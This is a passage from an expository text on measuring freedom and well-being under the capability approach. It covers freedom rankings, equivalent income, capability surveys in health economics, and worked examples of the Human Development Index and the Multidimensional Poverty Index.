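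Independence also causes trouble when options resemble each other. Suppose Ruth can travel only by a red bus and Nadia only by train, and then both gain a blue bus. By independence they are still equally free, though Nadia can now choose between a bus and a train, and Ruth only between two buses. In a later paper, Pattanaik and Xu grouped similar options together and counted the groups (summarised in Ryan 2012, *Freedom of Opportunity*). That puts Nadia ahead of Ruth, but it still counts Omar's three miserable ways of getting to work separately, because they are not at all alike.

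### Options that someone might want

Economists brought preferences back in to distinguish good options from bad ones. The simplest way is to value a set of options by the best one in it, as ordinary consumer theory does. Ruth then ranks above Omar if both would rather take the bus than do any of the three things open to him. But this method implies that Ruth loses nothing if someone steals her bicycle, as long as she prefers the bus. Sen rejected this result with his example of fasting.

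An economist could combine the two tests, so that one set ranks above another only if its best option is at least as good and it has at least as many options. This cautious rule can't rank Ruth against Omar, because her best option is better but he has more options.

Foster (1993), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, proposed a more promising rule for people who don't yet know what they will want. He lists several preference rankings a person might turn out to have. One set offers more *effective freedom* than another if, on every one of these rankings, it contains an option that beats everything in the other set. Suppose Ruth will cycle if she wants to arrive quickly and take the bus if she wants to arrive dry. On both rankings she has something better than anything Omar has, so her two options offer more effective freedom than his three. Under this rule, the theft of her bicycle matters, because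 she might have wanted it.

The answer depends on which rankings the economist lists. If there is only one, the rule again values a set by its best option. If the list includes every possible ranking, even that of someone who loves being carried to work, one set outranks another only when it contains all of the other's options and more. Puppe and Xu report in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings* that Pattanaik and Xu suggested in 1998 that economists list the preferences a reasonable person might have. This is sensible, but someone has to decide what a reasonable person might want, which is close to the question that divided Sen and Nussbaum over lists of capabilities.

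Puppe and Xu examine a rule that counts only "essential" options, the ones whose loss would reduce a person's freedom. To compare two sets, the economist combines them, finds the essential options in the combined set, and checks which set supplied more of them. Suppose nobody who had a car would want any of three slow buses, but some people who had a car would still like to walk or cycle. The three buses beat walking and cycling by 3 to 2, and walking and cycling beat the car by 2 to 1. But the car beats the buses by 1 to 0, because no bus is essential when the car is available. The ranking is therefore circular. Puppe and Xu take such results to suggest that economists need to know more about the options than which ones are essential.

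Another approach is to assume that a measure of capability already exists. Basu and López-Calva describe a model by the economist Carmen Herrero (1996), in which every capability set has an index number that never falls when the set grows. Herrero applies Rawls's idea by dividing goods so that the person with the lowest index does as well as possible. She proves that this is the only division that satisfies a set of six conditions. She also shows that if a higher index always brings higher utility, some divisions are Pareto efficient in both capabilities and utilities. However, the evidence on adaptation gives reason to doubt that utility always rises with capability, and economists do not have such an index.

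It can even be unclear which options a person has. Basu and López-Calva imagine a party with a hundred guests and ten chairs, where one chair stays empty because most people would rather stand and talk. They compare it with a train that has a hundred passengers and ten seats, where one seat stays empty because everyone is too polite to take it. The two scenes look the same to an observer, but any guest at the party is free to sit, and it would be wrong to say that of every passenger. What a person can do depends partly on what other people want, not only on what is physically available. Basu and López-Calva conclude that, for now, economists may have to judge societies by the functionings people achieve.

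*Beyond Welfarism* (2021) is more pessimistic about the approach as a whole, arguing that its typical features are not enough to value freedom for itself, deal with adaptation and respect people's diversity all at once. The rankings above show why this is hard. Counting options doesn't require a view of what people should want, but it gives kerbs and buses the same weight. Using people's preferences corrects that, but if people have learned to want little, the ranking will reflect it.

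### Equivalent income

In *Capabilities, functionings and refined functionings*, Fleurbaey (2006) questions whether a person's capability set contains more information than her functionings. An economist who knows only that Ruth could have eaten all week doesn't know whether she did. Fleurbaey prefers what Sen calls *refined functionings*, which record what a person does together with what she could have done instead.

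An economist who has recorded several functionings still needs to weigh them. Fleurbaey and the Belgian economist Erik Schokkaert have developed a measure that takes the weights from each person's own preferences. A person's *equivalent income* is the income that would leave her as well off as she is now, in her own judgment, if she also had the best level of everything else that counts, such as health.

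Suppose Ruth earns £20,000 a year and is in perfect health. Omar earns £24,000 but has constant back pain, and he would give up £9,000 a year to be rid of it. His equivalent income is £15,000 and hers is £20,000, so Omar is worse off although he earns more. His mood doesn't affect the calculation, so the cheerful kidney patients would rightly have low equivalent incomes.

In *Beyond GDP*, Decancq and Schokkaert (2014) propose five principles for a measure of well-being, recommend equivalent income because it satisfies them, and use it to compare well-being in Europe. *Equity in Health and Equivalent Incomes* estimates equivalent incomes from a representative survey in France by contingent valuation, which means asking people what they would pay for something they cannot buy, in this case better health. *Equivalent Income and Fair Evaluation of Health Care* uses the measure to weight each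 person's money in a cost-benefit analysis. This improves on weighting by income alone, which would give Omar's pounds less weight than Ruth's.

People may also disagree about what makes life worth living, and *Measuring Well-Being and Lives Worth Living* (2019) shows that equivalent income can then be misleading. Suppose Omar needs an equivalent income of £12,000 to find his life worth living and has £11,000, while Nadia needs £6,000 and has £9,000. Equivalent income ranks Omar above Nadia, although only she finds her life worth living. The paper proposes subtracting each person's threshold from their equivalent income, which gives Omar minus £1,000 and Nadia £3,000.

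Nussbaum would object more deeply that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. A woman who thinks wives have to put up with beatings might give up very little income to be safe from them, so her equivalent income would be close to her actual income. Someone who never learned to read may put a low value on schooling for the same reason. Asking people about trade-offs avoids the mistakes that come from measuring their mood, but it doesn't correct for adapted preferences.

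Equivalent income also leaves out freedom. In *Well being measurement and fairness*, Fleurbaey starts from the principle that a person is better off on a higher indifference curve, the line joining all the situations she finds equally good. He concludes that neither measures of happiness nor measures of opportunity satisfy this principle. If Ruth gains an option she will never use and doesn't care about, her capability set grows but she stays on the same curve. An economist therefore has to choose between always following people's preferences and counting opportunities for their own sake, much as Kaplow and Shavell's theorem suggests.

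### Asking people what they can do

An interviewer can easily find out whether Omar went out last week. It is harder to find out whether he could have gone out on the days he stayed at home. Most early studies therefore measured functionings.

In 1990, Erik Schokkaert and Luc Van Ootegem published one of the first empirical applications of Sen's approach, using questionnaire answers from unemployed people in Belgium in the late 1970s. They derived the functionings from the answers rather than choosing them in advance. To do this they used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying features behind answers that tend to go together. It gave them six features, which they labelled social isolation, happiness, physical functioning, contact with close family and friends, level of activity, and financial situation. Robeyns summarises the result as showing that unemployment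 benefit may restore a person's income without restoring all her functionings. Basu and López-Calva add that income was a poor indicator of deprivation among the Belgian men.

A government that looked only at income might have thought that a generous benefit had solved the problem. But the study does not measure what the unemployed could have done. That matters less for isolation than for some other functionings. Few people choose to be lonely, so someone who is lonely probably lacks the chance of company. We could be much less sure that someone who doesn't vote or go to church lacks the chance to do so.

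Factor analysis can also find only dimensions that the questionnaire covers. In "The Development of Capability Indicators" (2009), Paul Anand and colleagues instead started from Nussbaum's list. They wrote more than sixty questions covering each of the ten capabilities and put them to about a thousand adults in Britain. Many of the questions concerned opportunities and limits, such as whether respondents could meet friends socially, how safe they felt walking near home, and whether they expected discrimination.

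Anand and colleagues then compared the answers with how satisfied people were with their lives. They found links across a wide range of capabilities, not only those that money buys, and no fundamental differences between men and women or between age groups. This gives Nussbaum's list some support, since people who lacked these opportunities tended to be less satisfied. But Nussbaum would not want to drop a capability that turned out to have no link with satisfaction, because that would make satisfaction the test of what counts. The study's main achievement was to show that researchers can ask about capabilities in an ordinary survey.

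Robeyns describes Schokkaert's 2007 suggestion that economists weight each functioning by how much it contributes to life satisfaction, after removing ethically suspect influences. An economist who did this would not count Omar's sunny temperament as evidence that he needs less. The difficulty is deciding which influences to remove.

### Capabilities in health economics

Health economists have done the most to put capability questions to practical use. To compare treatments, they usually ask patients about their health and combine the answers into a score. A common questionnaire, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. It works well for a hip replacement but is less suitable for a lunch club that gives a lonely widower some friends, because his answers may hardly change.

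Joanna Coast and colleagues in Britain developed the ICECAP questionnaires to measure capabilities, one for older people in 2006 and one for all adults in 2012. To decide what to ask, they interviewed members of the public about what mattered in their lives. The adult version has five questions, about stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Each has four possible answers, which describe what the person is able to have or do. On attachment, for example, the answers range from being able to have a lot of love, friendship and support to being unable to have any. The five questions allow 1,024 combinations of answers.

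To value each combination, the researchers then showed 413 British adults descriptions of lives and asked which feature of each life was best and which was worst. They used these choices to calculate a score for each combination, from 0 for no capability on any question to 1 for full capability on all five. Economists can use the scores to compare a lunch club with a home-help service.

Coast's team took its questions from interviews, so its method is closer to Sen's than to Nussbaum's, although interviews are not public debate. The questions still overlap with Nussbaum's list. Attachment resembles affiliation and emotions, autonomy is close to practical reason, and enjoyment includes play. The questions do not cover politics, other species or, specifically, safety from violence.

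Because the score adds the answers together, more enjoyment can make up for less autonomy. In 2015 Paul Mitchell, Tracy Roberts, Pelham Barton and Coast proposed a version closer to Nussbaum's thresholds. It gives full marks to anyone who reaches the third of the four levels on all five questions, and counts only shortfalls below that. A service that brings a very lonely man up to the threshold then counts for more than one that further improves a contented man's life.

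People answer these questions about themselves, so adaptation can affect the answers. A widow who has never gone out alone may say that she is as independent as she wants to be. Asking what she is "able" to do reduces this problem, because she can be content and still know that she can't go out. It doesn't remove the problem, since she may not have considered what she could do if her family let her.

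### The Human Development Index

Most people have met the capability approach through the Human Development Index (HDI), whose creation Basu and López-Calva credit to the approach. Haq wanted a single number that was as simple as income per person but better reflected how people live, so the index covers only health, education and income.

To calculate India's Human Development Index for 2023, the UN Development Programme scored each part of the index between 0 and 1 by comparing India's figures with fixed minimum and maximum values.

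1. **Health.** Life expectancy was 72 years, and the limits are 20 and 85. The score is (72 − 20) ÷ 65 = 0.800.
2. **Education.** A child starting school could expect 13 years of it, out of a maximum of 18, and adults had an average of 6.9 years, out of 15. The two scores are 0.722 and 0.460, and their average is 0.591.
3. **Income.** Income per person was about $9,047 after allowing for local prices, and the limits are $100 and $75,000. The index uses logarithms, because an extra dollar does more for a poor person. The score is ln(9,047 ÷ 100) ÷ ln(75,000 ÷ 100) = 0.681.
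4. **HDI.** The three scores are multiplied together and the cube root taken: (0.800 × 0.591 × 0.681)^(1/3) = 0.685.

In the Human Development Report of May 2025, India and Bangladesh tied for 130th place out of 193 on the Human Development Index. Iceland came first with 0.972 and South Sudan last with 0.388. Countries with similar incomes usually have similar scores, but there are large exceptions. Qatar's income per person is more than twice Portugal's, yet Qatar came 43rd and Portugal 40th. One reason is that the index doesn't count income above $75,000, and another is that Portuguese children can expect several more years of school.

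The weights in the Human Development Index are hard to see, but its formula implies how much income per person a country could lose in exchange for one more year of life expectancy and keep the same score. For small changes, this amount is Y × ln(Y ÷ 100) ÷ (L − 20), where Y is income per person and L is life expectancy. A country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60 could lose about $58 per person, while one with $60,000 and a life expectancy of 80 could lose about $6,400. Martin Ravallion objected in 2012 that the index seems to treat a year of life as worth far less in poor countries. Defenders can answer that the index describes countries and doesn't tell anyone how to spend money. But a minister who wanted to raise her country's rank would have a reason to act on these weights.

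The HDI measures life expectancy, which belongs to Nussbaum's first capability, and schooling, which is part of senses, imagination and thought. It also counts income, which is only a means. The index leaves out safety from violence, emotions, practical reason, affiliation, other species, play and political participation, and covers bodily health only through length of life. It also uses national averages, which Nussbaum distrusts. Since 2010 the reports have included a second index that lowers each country's score according to how unequally health, schooling and income are distributed. This adjustment lowered India's score by nearly a third, to 0.475. The second index helps, but a country can still offset bad schools with high incomes.

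### The Multidimensional Poverty Index

Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised a method that assesses each household instead of relying on averages. Their centre in Oxford and the UN Development Programme have used it since 2010 for the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI). The index covers ten possible deprivations in each household. Two concern health (an undernourished member, or the death of a child in the past five years) and two concern education (no member with six years of schooling, or a child out of school). Each of these four counts for 3/18. The other six concern cooking fuel, toilets, drinking water, electricity, housing and belongings, and each counts for 1/18. Everyone in a household is classed as poor if its deprivations add up to at least 6/18, or one third.

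Suppose a hamlet has ten people in three households:

| Household | People | Deprivations | Total | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's | 4 | Undernourished child, nobody with six years of schooling, cooking fuel, water | 8/18 | Yes |
| Omar's | 4 | Undernourished child, cooking fuel, toilet | 5/18 | No |
| Nadia's | 2 | Nobody with six years of schooling, child out of school, cooking fuel, toilet, electricity, housing | 10/18 | Yes |

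The *headcount* is the share of people who are poor, which is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The *intensity* is the average total among poor people. Four people have 8/18 and two have 10/18, so the average is 52/108, or 48.1%. The MPI is the headcount times the intensity: 0.60 × 0.481 = 0.289.

If Nadia's house now gets electricity, her household's total falls to 9/18, but both of its members are still poor, so a simple count of poor people would not change. The intensity, however, falls to 46.3% and the MPI to 0.278. The MPI therefore avoids the flaw Sen criticized in simple counts, which miss changes in how deprived the poor are.

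The October 2025 MPI results cover 109 countries with 6.3 billion people, of whom about 1.1 billion, or 18.3%, were poor. MPI results can differ sharply from those based on income. In the 2023 tables, about 69% of Ethiopians and 48% of Zambians were poor by the MPI, but about 27% of Ethiopians and 61% of Zambians lived on less than $2.15 a day, the World Bank's poverty line at the time. The income surveys were several years older than the MPI surveys, which may explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain why the ranking reversed. An aid agency that wanted to help the poorer of the two countries would choose Ethiopia by the MPI and Zambia by income.

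The MPI resembles Nussbaum's theory more than the HDI does, because it sets a minimum for each item and checks whether people reach it. But it then adds the items up, so it doesn't count anyone in Omar's household as poor, even though a child there is undernourished. Nussbaum would say that the child suffers an injustice regardless of the family's sanitation. A government could follow her by counting every household with any deprivation, but in many countries this would include most of the population and would not show where help is most urgent.

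The index also measures deprivation by household. If Ruth's husband had finished six years of school and she had never been, she would not count as deprived in schooling. This approach has some merit. Basu and López-Calva cite work by Basu and Foster on how people who can't read benefit from living with someone who can, for instance when a letter comes. But those benefits depend on the reader's willingness to help, and they don't let Ruth read in private. Applying Nussbaum's principle that each person is an end requires data on each person.

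The MPI covers more of Nussbaum's second capability than the HDI does, since it includes nutrition and shelter. It still has almost nothing on bodily integrity, emotions, practical reason, affiliation, other species, play or politics. This is mainly because it uses surveys that governments and aid agencies run in very different countries, and these seldom include comparable questions on those subjects. Alkire's centre has written short sets of questions on some of the missing subjects, including violence, shame and the power to make one's own decisions, and urged survey organisers to use them.

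### Measures beyond GDP

In 2008 French president Nicolas Sarkozy asked Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and the economist Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on the limits of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Its 2009 report recommended measuring eight aspects of well-being: material living standards, health, education, work and other activities, political voice, social connections, the environment, and insecurity. The commission did not insist on combining them into one number. These eight aspects are much closer to Nussbaum's list than the HDI is.

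The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, took up the idea in 2011 with its Better Life Index. Visitors to its website set their own weights for eleven topics and see how the ranking of countries changes. This makes the weights open, as Sen wanted, but visitors set them individually rather than through the public discussion he had in mind.

In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, UN member states asked for a small number of indicators that would go beyond GDP and that every country could use. In May 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an expert group to recommend them, led by Kaushik Basu, who wrote the survey with López-Calva, and the economist Nora Lustig. A short list is more likely to rival GDP in the news, but governments may stop noticing whatever it leaves out. Sen had this worry about lists, and his answer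 was to keep changing them, which makes it harder to compare one year with the next.

### Why economists have taken up so little of the approach

These indices have influenced governments and the United Nations more than academic welfare economics. Robeyns thinks this is due less to the approach's technical problems than to how economists see their subject. Most are taught that economics is free of value judgements and that questions about what is good belong to philosophers or voters. Colleagues may therefore tell a welfare economist who openly weighs health against schooling that her work is not economics. They rarely object when she uses income per person, although that measure also applies weights, in the form of prices.

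Welfare economics was already a small field that its leading figures thought neglected. Robeyns adds that some capability scholars within it would keep the usual models and methods and only replace utility with functionings or capabilities. Others want economists to use interviews, history and philosophy as well, and to give a fuller account of how people act. The first group has little in common with capability scholars in other subjects, who don't work with such models. The second group finds it hard to persuade other economists to take its work seriously, and some who share its aims have moved to other disciplines.

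Her explanation fits the reception of Nussbaum, who complains that economists close philosophical questions too early. But it does not explain everything, because the circular rankings and the party with ten chairs are real difficulties. Economists who were willing to make value judgements, such as Fleurbaey, also ran into them and turned to equivalent income. *Inequality, disadvantage and the capability approach*, though sympathetic to the approach, calls it "even more underdeveloped than typically assumed" and finds that it gives distinctive answers to only some questions.

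Whether economists measure capabilities also seems to depend on whether they need to. Health economists adopted capability questions because they had to evaluate services, such as social care, whose benefits existing questionnaires largely missed. A tax economist studying a change in income tax has no such need, because she can use existing income data on millions of people. Capability surveys cover far fewer people, and few follow the same people long enough to show what a policy changed.
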